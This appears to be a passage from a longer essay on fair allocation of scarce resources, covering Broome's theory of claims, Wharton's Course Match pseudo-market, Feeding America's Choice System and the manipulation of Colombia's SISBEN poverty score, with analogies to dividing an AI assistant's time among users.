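John Broome's "Fairness" (1990) separates claims from other reasons for giving someone a good. A claim is a duty owed to that particular person. An assistant may have a reason to help Ana because her project will make money for the company, but that doesn't necessarily give her a claim. Broome argues that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have claims of strength 3 and 1 on eight hours of effort, the first should get six hours and the second should get two.

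This makes fairness entirely comparative. In a passage quoted in *Treating Broome Fairly* (Piller 2017), Broome writes that if people have equal claims and all of them get nothing, "fairness has been perfectly achieved". By this standard, an assistant that refused to help anyone would be fair. But Broome thinks there are other reasons to satisfy claims, and that they can outweigh fairness, so the assistant could still be wrong to refuse.

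When a good can't be divided, such as the only overnight slot for a long computing job, Broome recommends a lottery, because a chance of winning partly makes up for not getting the good. People with equal claims get equal chances. Sharadin (2016) explains in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims* that Broome favours a weighted lottery when claims are unequal. Claims of 3 and 1 would give chances of 75% and 25%. Giving the slot directly to the person with the stronger claim would ignore the weaker claim.

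Critics object that the weights are almost impossible to calculate. Nobody knows whether one claim is three times as strong as another. A rough weighting may still be fairer than ignoring a clear difference, but it lets people argue for better odds. If the person with the weaker claim persuades the assistant that both claims are equal, their chance doubles from 25% to 50%.

Lazenby (2014) argues in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries* that chances should count only after we have made the outcome itself as fair as possible, so a lottery could settle ties but never justify a less fair outcome. This is an objection to Broome, who thinks that the fairness of a lottery can outweigh some unfairness in the outcome.

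Lotteries can also do a lot of harm when the stakes are unequal. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, accepts that if we can save either one person or five, the only fair procedure is to toss a coin. He would still save the five, because he thinks the greater good outweighs fairness in this case. But pursuing the greatest good also has problems. Dworkin recounts that when Oregon ranked medical treatments by cost-effectiveness, the computer put capping a tooth above removing an appendix, because the money for one appendectomy could cap a great many teeth, and the commission had to change its definitions.

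### A disability and a hobby

Suppose 20 people share an assistant that can work 400 hours a month, and each wants it to complete 20 tasks in that time. For 18 of the people, each task takes one hour. Maya is blind, and her tasks take two hours each because the assistant has to describe every chart and rebuild inaccessible documents. Noah's tasks also take two hours each because he builds detailed historical maps as a hobby.

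| Policy | Maya | Noah | Each other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20 hours, 10 tasks | 20 hours, 10 tasks | 20 hours, 20 tasks |
| In proportion to the hours their tasks take | 36.4 hours, 18.2 tasks | 36.4 hours, 18.2 tasks | 18.2 hours, 18.2 tasks |
| Dworkin's insurance, with 10 hours of cover | 29.5 hours, 14.8 tasks | 19.5 hours, 9.8 tasks | 19.5 hours, 19.5 tasks |
| Broome's proportional claims, if Maya's is twice as strong | 38.1 hours, 19 tasks | 19 hours, 9.5 tasks | 19 hours, 19 tasks |

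The first two policies treat Maya and Noah alike. Equal shares leave both with half as many finished tasks as everyone else, and dividing the hours by what each person's tasks require makes the whole group give up time for Noah's maps. Under Dworkin's insurance, with a risk of 1 in 20, everyone gives up half an hour for ten hours of cover, and only Maya receives the ten hours. How much this helps her depends on how much cover people would have bought. Broome's rule gives her more here, but only because the example assumes that her claim is twice as strong. His theory covers how to use the strengths of claims, but not how to determine them.

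Under Scanlon's standard, priority depends on the task as well as the person. Maya's request for a readable payslip is more urgent than Noah's next map. But if Noah needs help with a hospital form and Maya wants ideas for a holiday, Noah should go first. An assistant could combine this with Dworkin's insurance by giving Maya a larger budget and doing the more urgent task first on a busy day.

Noah's choice also matters less if he had no good way of avoiding its consequences. Scanlon (1986) observes in *The Significance of Choice* that choice can make a crucial difference to how we assess an outcome, but he thinks its force depends on the conditions under which people choose. Suppose Noah's maps took one hour each until the assistant's supplier withdrew a mapping tool, and now take two. This is bad price luck, and it would be reasonable to give him extra hours to finish the map he is working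 on. It would be harder to justify giving him extra hours permanently, since he can now decide whether maps are worth two hours each.

Maya shouldn't have to explain her blindness every time she asks for help. If her employer already has a record of the adjustments she needs, it can use that record to set her larger budget once. This also gives Noah little opportunity to claim the same increase.

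## Course allocation at Wharton with equal budgets

Dworkin's auction is imaginary, but the Wharton School, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, has run something close to it since 2013. Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017), in *Course Match*, explain how it works. About 1,700 MBA students choose from up to 350 courses a semester, and the popular courses have too few seats. Wharton gives each student a budget of artificial credits. A program called Course Match then sets a price for every course and buys each student the best schedule they can afford. Wharton's *Course Match* page gives 13 August as the deadline for entering preferences for fall 2026, so the system is still in use. (Wharton calls the credits tokens, but they have nothing to do with the tokens of a language model.)

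### Why exactly equal budgets can fail

Kornbluth and Kushnir's *Undergraduate Course Allocation through Competitive Markets* (2024) traces pseudo-markets to a 1979 proposal by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser, in which people spend artificial money on chances of receiving something. If two people with equal budgets want the same overnight computing slot, each can buy a 50% chance of it, and a lottery decides who gets it. Students, however, need a definite schedule, and course seats can't be divided.

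In a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, everyone has the same budget, and each person gets the bundle they like best among those they can afford. Prices are set so that demand for each item equals supply, except that free items may go unclaimed. As in Dworkin's auction, the result is envy-free.

With indivisible items, such prices may not exist. Suppose Gita and Hugo have 100 credits each, and there is one seat in negotiation and one in accounting. Both students want to take both courses, but would choose negotiation if they could take only one. They have the same preferences and budget, so they want the same schedule at any prices, and each seat has either two buyers or none.

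In 2011 the economist Eric Budish showed that two small compromises avoid this problem. One is to make the budgets slightly unequal. If Hugo has 101 credits and Gita has 100, negotiation can cost 101 and accounting 100, so Hugo buys negotiation and Gita buys accounting. Gita envies Hugo, but only over one course. Hugo could not have bought both, because together they would have to cost 101 or less. One of them would then cost at most 50.50, and Gita would buy it too. If the students instead took turns picking whole schedules, whoever went first would take both seats.

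The other compromise is to accept a few empty seats or slightly overfull courses. Suppose three courses, A, B and C, have one seat each. Gita wants A and B, Hugo wants B and C, Iris wants A and C, and none of them wants one course alone. If Gita gets her pair, nobody takes C, so C has to be free. Hugo would then pay only for B, and Iris only for A. To stop both of them from buying their pairs, A and B must each cost more than a student's budget of about 100, so Gita can't afford her pair either. The same problem arises if Hugo or Iris gets a pair. But if A and B cost 50 each and C costs 60, Gita can buy her pair and the other two can't afford theirs, so the only error is an empty seat in C.

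Budish proved that there is always a set of prices that keeps the total error at or below √(*kM*/2), where *M* is the number of courses and *k* is the most courses any student takes. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in each course. With 300 courses and a maximum of eight per student, the limit is √1,200, or about 35, which is the total error if every course is off by two seats. The limit doesn't grow with the number of students, so it matters less at a large school.

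### How Course Match works

1. Students score each course from 0 to 100. They can also add or subtract up to 200 points for a pair of courses, for example because the two overlap. The program shows them which schedules their scores rank highest, so they can correct the scores.
2. Each student gets a base budget plus a small random tie-breaker. With 800 second-year students, the largest tie-breaker is 80 credits, or 1.6% of a budget of 5,000. Unspent credits expire at the end of the semester.
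3. The program starts from random prices and works out the best schedule each student can afford. It then adjusts the prices, mostly by raising those of overfull courses and lowering those of courses with empty seats, and tries again. It restarts from new random prices whenever five steps in a row bring no improvement.
4. The best prices it finds usually still overfill some courses. The program takes the most overfull course, raises its price until at least half of the excess has gone, and repeats this until every course fits its room.
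5. The higher prices leave more seats empty. The program therefore goes through the students one at a time, offering each a budget 10% larger to spend on courses that still have room.

For spring 2014, the search ran for 48 hours on seven rented servers and tried two million sets of prices. The best solution had errors of 42 seats after the price search, 86 after the program dealt with overfull courses, and 13 at the end. Late changes to the courses then forced Wharton to run the program again, and the seats left empty in the final version made up 0.07% of the value of all seats.

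### Different budgets for different years

Wharton's budgets are roughly equal only within a year group. In 2017, Wharton gave first-year students 4,000 credits and second-years 5,000 (Wharton, 2017). The *Spring 2025 Course Match newsletter* (2024) lists the same budgets, plus a bonus of 500 credits for second-years who had completed a survey. The *Fall 2026 Course Match Newsletter* (2026) lists a base budget of 5,000 and again offers 500 for the survey, which is more than six times the largest tie-breaker.

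If a course costs 4,500 credits, a first-year student with 4,000 can't have it, however much they want it. Second-years also go first when the program fills empty seats, and Wharton's *Course Match manual* (2020) gives them priority when students add courses afterwards. Budish and colleagues attribute this to an expectation at Wharton that second-years should have better access.

Columbia Business School, which also uses Course Match, reduces the budgets of students who have already secured credits through a separate application. According to the school's *MBA application only courses*, a student who has secured 1.5 credits this way loses 10% of their budget, and one who has secured 3 loses 20%. The pseudo-market works with any of these budgets, so whoever sets them decides how equal the shares are. An office that shared an assistant would also have to decide whether senior staff get the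 same budget as everyone else.

### Results compared with the old auction

Before 2013, Wharton students bid for courses themselves. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Buy low, sell high* (2008) describes an auction in which students started with 5,000 points and could sell seats to one another from the second round. Leftover points were worthless after graduation. Students had to guess what others would bid, and they could lose a course by bidding too little or have fewer points for other courses by bidding too much.

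| Measure | Auction | Course Match |
|---|---|---|
| Second-years with none of the 20 most expensive courses | 32% | 13% |
| Second-years with three or more of them | 5% | 0% |
| Inequality in the price of second-years' schedules (Gini index) | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Students who rated the system effective | 24% | 53% |
| Students who were satisfied with their schedule | 45% | 64% |
| Students who thought the allocation was fair | 28% | 65% |

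(The first three rows compare fall 2012 with fall 2013. The Gini index is 0 when all schedules cost the same. The last three rows count scores of 6 or 7 out of 7 in the 2013 and 2014 surveys.)

The auction's effectiveness rating had fallen from 43% in 2010 to 24% in its last year, so some of the improvement may reflect an unusually poor starting point. But 53% is higher than the auction's rating in any of those years. The price of a schedule is a weaker measure, because a student may love a course that nobody else wants. Comparing envy directly would be better, but the auction's bids don't show students' true preferences.

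### Can people report what they want?

In 2011, before Wharton switched systems, Budish and Kessler had 132 of its MBA students try both in a laboratory experiment, described in *Bringing Real Market Participants' Real Preferences into the Lab* (2016). Each student chose five courses from 25 that Wharton was about to offer. The students then saw pairs of schedules, such as their own and a classmate's, and said which they preferred.

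Under the new system, 31% of students envied at least one of the classmates' schedules they saw, compared with 42% under the auction. Fifty-six students preferred their schedule from the new system and 42 preferred the one from the auction, a difference that could be due to chance. According to the students' own scores, 74% could have taken part in a mutually beneficial swap after the auction, but only 17% after the new system.

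If the scores had been accurate, only 4% of students would have envied a classmate under the new system, but 31% did. Students contradicted their own scores in 15.6% of 1,662 choices between schedules, and more than three-quarters of them did so at least once. Most of these mistakes were small. Students went against their scores in 29% of choices when the two schedules were less than 10 points apart, but in only 7% when the gap was 100 or more.

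Students were better at ranking courses than at saying how much they wanted them. When the order of the courses was enough to predict a choice, 11% of choices contradicted the students' scores, compared with 32% when the prediction depended on the size of the scores. Students also couldn't express some preferences in the format, such as wanting at least one class every day from Monday to Thursday.

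The students' choices in the laboratory had no real consequences, so they may be more careful when they register for actual courses. Still, people who share an assistant would probably make similar mistakes if it asked them to score their tasks out of 100, even if they weren't trying to exaggerate. The assistant might learn more by showing them two possible plans for the week and asking which they prefer.

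### Why misreporting rarely pays

When an assistant adds up people's scores to allocate its effort, Ben can get more of it by multiplying his scores by ten. This doesn't work in Course Match, because his ranking of schedules and his budget stay the same.

Exaggerating the value of one course can hurt him. Suppose Ben has 5,000 credits and can choose from three courses:

| Course | Ben's true value | Price |
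|---|---|---|
| Finance | 60 | 4,000 |
| Marketing | 50 | 1,000 |
| Strategy | 40 | 3,500 |

If he scores the courses honestly, the program buys him finance and marketing, which are worth 110 to him. If he scores strategy at 100, it buys him marketing and strategy, which are worth only 90.

Ben could gain only if his false report moved prices in his favour, and one student among 1,700 has little influence on them. Economists call a rule strategy-proof in the large if the gain from misreporting shrinks towards zero as the number of participants grows. Budish and Kessler add that students have another reason to be honest, even in a small group, because each wants only one seat in a course. In many markets, a buyer can push down the price by pretending to want fewer units, but a student who does this doesn't get into the course. These protections are weaker for three people who share an assistant,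 since each has a large effect on prices and may want many hours of the same thing.

### The manipulations found in 2023

The formal guarantee of honesty holds only with far more students than any school has. In *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) therefore tested whether students at real schools could gain by lying. They first wrote a much faster program, which makes small changes to students' budgets as well as to prices. It solved even the largest problems in under an hour on a laptop. It didn't need the repair steps, because it left no overfull courses and no empty seats in courses with a price.

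A second program searched for profitable lies by raising or lowering a student's scores one course at a time. It found almost none at two of the three schools. At the third, which had about 500 students, it found 20 who could gain by lying without knowing their classmates' exact preferences. Their schedules improved by 7.4% on average.

For example, suppose Gita and Hugo both want the last seat in negotiation, while economics has a low price but is already full. Hugo falsely lists economics as his second choice. If he misses out on negotiation, the program will now buy him a seat in economics and overfill the course. The program can avoid that error by raising Hugo's budget above Gita's, which gives him the seat in negotiation.

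To prevent this, the researchers barred budget changes that would make a student envy someone who had started with a smaller budget. Eleven students could still gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose Gita started with a larger budget than Hugo and prefers independent study to negotiation. Independent study is free and open to everyone, so she is sure to get it, and the program doesn't count her as envying Hugo's seat in negotiation, even though she would like both courses. If she falsely ranks independent study below negotiation, the program counts her as envious and the rule protects her.

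The final version of the rule checks whether Gita would prefer Hugo's schedule with any free courses added to it. She would, so the rule protects her without her having to lie. With this change, the search found no student at that school who could gain without knowing their classmates' exact preferences. It found 117 such students under Harvard Business School's system, where students take turns picking courses. A version of the new program is now in commercial use.

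The search covered only simple lies, so students might still find cleverer ones. It also didn't cover Wharton's original program, which was too slow to run so many times.

### Students who need a course to graduate

A student who needs a course to graduate doesn't get a larger budget than a classmate who is merely curious about it. The student can give the course the maximum score, but that doesn't help if the price is above their budget. In fall 2013, Wharton's most expensive course cost 1.31 times the average budget.

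A larger budget would be a clumsy solution, because the student could spend the extra credits on any course. Kornbluth and Kushnir keep budgets almost equal and give students priority in particular courses. Suppose a course has 30 seats. Twelve final-year students from its own department want a seat and have the highest priority, so they get in without spending credits. Another 40 students have the next level of priority and compete for the remaining 18 seats, which are priced in credits. Students with lower priority can't get in.

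The program sets all of these prices from one number per course, *t*. A student at priority level *r* pays *t* − (*r* − 1)*b*, or nothing if that is negative, where *b* is slightly more than the largest budget. For example, with a largest budget of 100, *b* = 101 and *t* = 240, the prices from the lowest priority level to the highest are 240, 139, 38 and 0, so only students at the top two levels can afford the course. Budish's limit on errors still holds because there is still only one number per course.

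Kornbluth and Kushnir simulated this system for 6,023 undergraduates and 756 courses at a private American university. They compared it with a version of what many universities do now, in which older students choose first and departments reserve some seats. The new system reduced the share of students who envied someone whose priority was the same or lower in every course from 17.2% to 9.1%, a difference of almost 500 students. It also reduced the share who could have improved their schedule with a seat that went to someone with lower priority from 16.2% to zero.

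Older students gained the most. Among third-years, 21.3% preferred their new schedule and 12.4% preferred the old one. First-years were slightly more likely to prefer the old one, by 13.7% to 12.9%, partly because older students took an average of 135 more seats. These figures depend on preferences that Kornbluth and Kushnir estimated from enrolment records, which don't show what students would have chosen if no course had been full.

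Priorities can also prevent useful swaps. If Gita has priority in accounting but prefers negotiation, and Hugo has priority in negotiation but prefers accounting, each can end up with the course they like less. Year and department are also only a rough guide to need. A final-year student gets priority even if they have already met every requirement, while someone from another department may need the course and not get it. But the university already knows each student's year and department, so nobody gains by exaggerating their need.

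An assistant could use the same approach for an overnight computing slot. In the last three days of each month, the staff who close the accounts would get the slot without spending credits, and at other times everyone would have to spend them. This would help with needs the office can predict, but not with emergencies.

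## Feeding America's food budgets sized by need

Feeding America's pseudo-market gives larger budgets to food banks in areas with more poverty, whereas Wharton's gives students in the same year almost equal budgets. Feeding America collects surplus food from manufacturers and distributors and shares it among about 210 regional food banks, most of which supply local pantries and soup kitchens. Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, puts the amount of food at 300 million pounds a year. Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago, helped design the system and has produced much of the evidence on it.

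### The queue before 2005

Until 2005, Feeding America used a measure of local need called the goal factor to decide how much food to offer each food bank. According to Prendergast's draft paper *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2016), the goal factor was the average of an area's share of the US population and its share of the country's poor. An area with 1% of the population and 2% of the poor had a goal factor of 1.5%. If Feeding America had 200 million pounds of food to give out in a year, that area's food bank had a goal of 3 million pounds.

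Feeding America offered each truckload first to the food bank furthest below its goal. The food bank had four to six hours to accept and had to pay for transport. If it refused, Feeding America called the next one in the queue.

From 2002 to 2004, a food bank with a 1% higher goal factor received about 1% more pounds of food, as the system's designers intended. But an area's overall need for food didn't show whether its food bank needed a particular truckload. Food banks got most of their food from local donors, and Feeding America couldn't see what they already had. It offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank when the food bank already had a warehouse full of them. The formula also counted a pound of potato chips the same as a pound of peanut butter.

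Except for fresh produce, every load offered to a food bank counted towards its goal, whether it accepted the load or not. If Idaho turned down 30,000 pounds of tinned fruit, it still moved 30,000 pounds closer to its goal and lost its place in the queue. Feeding America used this rule because donors wanted their warehouses cleared quickly, but it encouraged food banks to take food that others could have used better. *Choice by Design*, a study by Altmann, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, estimates that food banks were about three times as willing to accept a load under the queue as under the system that replaced it.

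Feeding America chose to use artificial credits rather than sell the food for money. Selling it would have shown what each food bank wanted, but food banks in the poorest areas might have been the least able to raise money.

### Bidding with shares

The new system, called the Choice System, began in July 2005. Each food bank receives credits called shares in proportion to its goal factor and can spend them only on food in the system. Twice each weekday, it can bid on truckloads listed on a website.

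The sales are sealed first-price auctions. Food banks bid without seeing each other's bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. Such an auction isn't strategy-proof, but bidders can gain by understating what a load is worth to them rather than exaggerating it. Suppose a food bank would pay up to 5,000 shares for a load of pasta and expects the next-highest bid to be about 3,000. It would do better to bid 3,200 than 5,000, though it might lose if it has guessed wrong. Bidding 8,000 to look needy would only cost it more shares.

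Prendergast argued for charging the winner the second-highest bid, which would have reduced the need for this guesswork. The committee that designed the system preferred the simpler rule that winners pay what they bid. Bidders can look up past prices to help them decide how much to bid.

Food banks can save shares, which keep their value, but Feeding America stops giving a food bank more once it holds 200,000. Food banks can also make negative bids, down to −2,000, for food that few of them want. A food bank that wins a load of fizzy drinks with a bid of −500 receives 500 shares for taking it. Negative bids replaced a penalty for refusing unwanted food.

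At midnight, Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day in proportion to each food bank's goal factor. If food banks spend 10,000 shares, one with 2% of the total goal factor gets 200 of them. The committee had worried that large food banks would take all the best food. One director was delighted to learn that if Los Angeles spent a huge number of shares on frozen chicken, the other food banks would get most of those shares that night.

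Several other rules help small food banks:

- Bids are sealed and loads appear at least two hours before the deadline, so a food bank doesn't need someone watching the website to outbid rivals at the last minute.
- Food banks can bid jointly and split a truckload.
- Those with a goal factor below the median can borrow shares without interest for an expensive load. At least half of their later allocations go towards the debt until they have repaid it.
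- A food bank can ask a Feeding America employee to bid for it.
- A committee of food bank directors can raise a food bank's goal factor by up to 50% for up to three years, for example after a natural disaster.

Borrowing was popular, and food banks used it for about 11% of winning bids from 2008 to 2011. They rarely asked an employee to bid for them, and as of 2017 none had appealed to the committee.

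### What food banks bought

Prendergast studied 64,570 auctions from 2005 to 2011. A food bank could buy 49 pounds of fresh produce for the price of one pound of cereal. Many food banks already had as much produce as they could use, so the low price doesn't mean they thought vegetables were nearly worthless. The old formula couldn't account for what a food bank already had.

He then divided food into cheaper and more expensive types, and food banks into two groups according to which type they favoured.

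| Millions of pounds a year for an average food bank | Cheaper food | More expensive food |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix for everyone, as in the old system | 1.91 | 0.573 |
| Food banks that favoured expensive food | 1.15 | 0.685 |
| Food banks that favoured cheaper food | 2.30 | 0.514 |

(The figures assume that both groups spent the same proportion of their shares.)

Since he grouped the food banks by what they bought, the direction of these differences is expected, but their size is more informative. The first group gave up 760,000 pounds of cheaper food for only 112,000 pounds of expensive food, which suggests that it already had plenty of staples.

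Some well-supplied food banks also left shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else. With this effect included, the group that favoured cheaper food got 66% more of it than under the old mix, and 10% more of the expensive food.

After the change, a food bank with a 10% higher goal factor received only 4.3% more pounds of food, instead of 10% more. Budgets still followed the goal factor, so this was not a retreat from allocating by need. Food banks with high goal factors tended to spend their shares on smaller amounts of better food, or to save them. The weaker link between pounds and the goal factor is the strongest evidence that the new system itself changed the allocation, because the system removed the rule that had tied the two together. However, no group of food banks stayed in the old queue for comparison.

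### More food, and the value of choice

The supply of food also rose. Feeding America allocated 200 to 220 million pounds a year before the change and about 350 to 370 million from 2006 to 2011. In the first seven months, food banks bought 192 million pounds through the auctions, compared with about 140 million by that point in a normal year.

The new system probably contributed to the increase in food. Feeding America could accept donations that it would once have struggled to place, and food banks could sell their own surplus for shares, which added about 12 million pounds of food a year. But the increase only coincided with the change, so other causes are possible. Prendergast also cautions that some of the extra food would have reached charities anyway.

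His 2016 draft uses a structural model to estimate the value of letting food banks choose. The model describes how food banks make decisions, and its numbers are estimated from their behaviour. It assumes that each additional pound of cheap food is worth less than the last. Suppose another load of staples is worth 2 to a well-stocked food bank and 6 to a poorly stocked one, and that each load moved between them narrows the gap by 2. Moving two loads brings both values to 4, for a total gain of 4. If the gap were twice as wide, moving four loads would gain 16. The model therefore estimates larger gains when food banks' purchases differ more from the old equal mix.

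The draft estimates the gain at 8.89% of the value of all the food that food banks handle, including local donations. This is equivalent to 260 million pounds a year, almost 90% of the amount allocated through the auctions. The estimate assumes that the auctions supply 10% of food banks' food. The gain would be 135 million pounds if they supplied 5%, and 355 million if they supplied 20%.

The published version, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022), gives a much lower estimate. It finds that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year, and that shorter journeys saved another $16 million. Small food banks also received 72% more pounds of food per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition.

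Altmann used bids from 2014 to 2017, including losing ones, to infer how much food each food bank had in stock, and then simulated the old queue. Switching from the queue to the Choice System was equivalent to increasing the amount of food by 32.7%, and it left 87.9% of food banks better off on average. The 32.7% figure requires a common unit of value, as the totals for Ana, Ben and Chloe did. Altmann gets one by assuming that part of the variation in valuations is equally large at every food bank. The 87.9% figure doesn't require that assumption.

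These are causal estimates only if the models describe food banks' behaviour well. Altmann's simulations suggest that about 36% of the gain came from letting food banks show how much they wanted each load, and 48% from letting them see a day's loads together instead of one at a time. An assistant could similarly show people all of tomorrow's free slots before anyone had to choose.

The auctions don't increase the supply of scarce food. In November 2025, after a government shutdown had disrupted other sources of baby formula, a food bank in Missouri won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares but lost a load of formula to a food bank in New York that bid 40,000. According to Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution*, that was more than the Missouri food bank had in its account. The winning bid doesn't prove that babies in New York had less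 formula, because bids also depend on how many shares each food bank has. If two food banks are each willing to spend half their shares, the one with 80,000 will outbid the one with 30,000.

### How much, and of what

Feeding America separates two decisions that the old system made together. The goal factor still determines the size of each food bank's claim, but bids now determine which food it gets. Idaho's goal factor may have been a good estimate of how many people there needed food, but it was a mistake to conclude from it that they needed potatoes.

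This separation also removes much of the reward for exaggerating. Ben could get more of the assistant's effort by claiming that his work was urgent, but a food bank that bids as if it were desperate runs out of shares sooner.

The budgets can still be wrong. The goal factor leaves out local donations, so two areas with the same poverty get the same budget even if one has a food factory nearby. The committee considered counting nearby producers, but its members knew of food banks that were close to a major distributor and still short of food. Food bank directors also opposed basing budgets on past purchases. Such budgets would have given food banks a reason to change what they bought to look needier, much as Accenture's reviews give staff a reason to keep using Claude.

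### A formula for an assistant's users

Food banks don't produce the population and poverty figures that set their budgets, so they have little opportunity to distort them. An office would need figures that are similarly hard to manipulate. Headcount is fairly safe, because every extra person needs a salary. Deadlines and project sizes say more about need, but they usually come from the managers whose teams would benefit. (Colombia's poverty score shows that even an official formula can be vulnerable to manipulation.)

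Suppose a support team has 60 clients and a research team has 20, and the office issues credits in proportion to clients. The support team gets 75% of the credits. If the support team leaves 20 former clients on its list, its share rises to 80%. An exaggerated bid uses up a team's credits each time it wins, but an exaggerated client list brings in extra credits every day until someone corrects it. The office should therefore check the client lists rather than whether each request is really urgent.

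People can also benefit from a change in the formula without lying. The 2005 reforms replaced the old goal factor with one that gives a weight of 0.73 to each person below the poverty line, 0.22 to each person between the line and 185% of it, and 0.05 to everyone else. These weights reflect how often each group uses food pantries and soup kitchens. In a hypothetical country of 100 million people, 15 million are in each of the first two groups. An area with 300,000 people in the first group, 200,000 in the second and 500,000 others would have a goal factor of 1.5% under the old formula and 1.62% under the new one, so its budget would be 8% larger. In an office, senior managers might push for weights that favour their own departments.

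Returning spent credits works less well in a small group. Suppose Ana is entitled to four-sixths of the credits, and Ben and Chloe to one-sixth each. If Ana wins with a bid of 30, she gets 20 back at midnight and has spent only 10, while Ben would get 5 back and have spent 25 on the same bid. So Ana can bid much more aggressively. The effect is small with 210 food banks. An office could avoid it by issuing new credits on a fixed schedule, regardless of what people had spent.

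Prendergast thinks the Choice System works partly because food banks can wait. More than a million pounds of food arrive every day, and a food bank that loses an auction today expects to keep bidding for years. But an AI assistant's user who needs a report by six o'clock can't wait for tomorrow's auction, and a user who is leaving the company on Friday has no reason to save credits for next week.

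## Gaming of Colombia's poverty score

Feeding America bases food banks' budgets on population and poverty figures that the food banks can't alter. Colombia's government also used a formula to measure need, but it left local officials to collect and process the survey answers. The resulting poverty score was called SISBEN, from the Spanish for "System of Beneficiary Selection". Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, estimate that about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, when Colombia's population was about 40 million.

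### How the score worked

Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods with a detailed questionnaire. Each answer was worth a fixed number of points, and the points added up to a score from 0 for the poorest families to 100 for the least poor. An urban family usually needed a score of 47 or less to qualify for a programme. Until 2002, the main benefit was subsidised health insurance.

The weights in Camacho and Conover's web appendix give this score for a hypothetical family of five:

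| Part of the score | The family's answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Brick walls, tiled roof with no ceiling, cement floor, two basic appliances | 17.35 |
| Utilities | Mains water, toilet connected to a sewer, rubbish collection | 17.36 |
| Education and social security | Main earner is self-employed, began secondary school and has no social security; the older members average six years of schooling | 9.97 |
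| Household | Two children, two people in work, two rooms, income per head of 30% of the minimum wage | 4.73 |
| Total | | 49.41 |

This family's score is 2.41 points above the cutoff. If someone records the cement floor as bare earth, the score drops by 3.70 points to 45.71 and the family qualifies. The family would struggle to deceive an interviewer who can see the floor, but a clerk could change the record later.

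### Interviews before elections, then lower scores

Camacho and Conover analysed the records of about 18 million people in towns and cities. In the early years, the number of interviews rose around local elections, most noticeably before the mayoral election of 1997. Many people believed that an interview alone made them eligible, so a mayor could win support just by sending out more interviewers. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt.

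Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to local officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Until then, about as many people had scored just above the threshold of 47 as just below it. Roughly speaking, in 1998 the share of people at a score just below the threshold was 0.87 percentage points higher than the share at a score just above it, and by 2001 the difference was 1.68 points. These differences are large, because each point on a 100-point scale holds only 1% of people on average.

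Camacho and Conover also looked for families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers. They flagged about 415,000 people, 97% of whom had scores below 47. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods but all had a score of 31 and gave the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker had handled all of them.

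When Camacho and Conover recalculated scores from the recorded answers, most matched the official ones, so cheaters had usually changed the answers and let the computer program calculate the score.

Mayors couldn't serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run again later, and each vote mattered more in a close race. Camacho and Conover found that in the six months before an election, the jump at 47 was larger where the winner's margin in the previous election had been narrower. A margin 18 points narrower went with a jump 0.18 standard deviations larger, or roughly 15% of the average jump. They found no clear link when they measured the jump earlier in the electoral cycle, which fits the idea that mayors were seeking votes. The main result rests on only 132 observations, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

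### What a jump can and cannot show

Living conditions vary gradually across a population, so a sudden drop in the number of scores just above 47 needs an explanation. Camacho and Conover tested several that didn't involve cheating. The formula itself doesn't cause the drop, since a simulation of all of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers produced no such drop. A recession in 1999 may have lowered many scores, but that wouldn't explain why the drop comes at 47. When they applied the formula to national household surveys from 1997 and 2003, in which people had no reason to cheat, the scores were smoothly distributed.

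The gap between the numbers of people at neighboring scores is a poor measure of how much cheating there is. Suppose 1,000 people truly belong at each score from 45 to 50, and an official takes 300 people from each of 48, 49 and 50 and lowers their scores by three points. There are now 1,300 people at 47 and 700 at 48, a gap of 600. If the official gives the same 900 people a score of 31 instead, there are 1,000 people at 47 and 700 at 48, so the gap is only 300. If the 900 people come from scores in the 60s and go to 31, there is no gap between 47 and 48.

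A jump also doesn't show who lied. Camacho and Conover mention stories of families who hid their possessions or borrowed other people's children for the interview. The timing and the repeated answers are better evidence against officials than the jump is.

A jump also can't rule out that the people with altered scores needed help. The formula only estimated poverty, and some families just above 47 may have been as poor as families below it. If officials had chosen the neediest of these families, the cheating would have done some good. Camacho and Conover think the cheating was probably wasteful if officials chose people for their political connections.

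Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003, kept the new formula secret and limited interviews before elections in certain municipalities. But Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that documents manipulation by individuals under the new system.

### Doctors who rank their own patients

American transplant centres assess how urgently patients need a new heart, but each centre also wants hearts for its own patients. In October 2018 the United States introduced six categories of urgency, with Status 1 the highest. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* explains that the old top category had held too many patients, whose urgency varied widely. The new system set standard definitions and was meant to reduce requests for exceptions.

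A patient's status depends partly on their treatment. For example, a patient with a balloon pump, a device in the aorta that helps a weak heart, can qualify for Status 2. A doctor can therefore raise a patient's status without lying, by choosing a more aggressive treatment, which can expose the patient to complications. This is more like Amazon's staff using tokens to climb a leaderboard than a Colombian clerk changing an answer.

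*The Impact of the New Heart Allocation Policy* compared 1,606 candidates from before the change with 1,567 from after it. The share with balloon pumps rose by 4 percentage points, and the share on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs, rose by 1.2. The share on low-dose drugs to strengthen the heartbeat fell by 18 points. The share in Status 2 was 14 points higher than predicted from the earlier patients' conditions and treatments.

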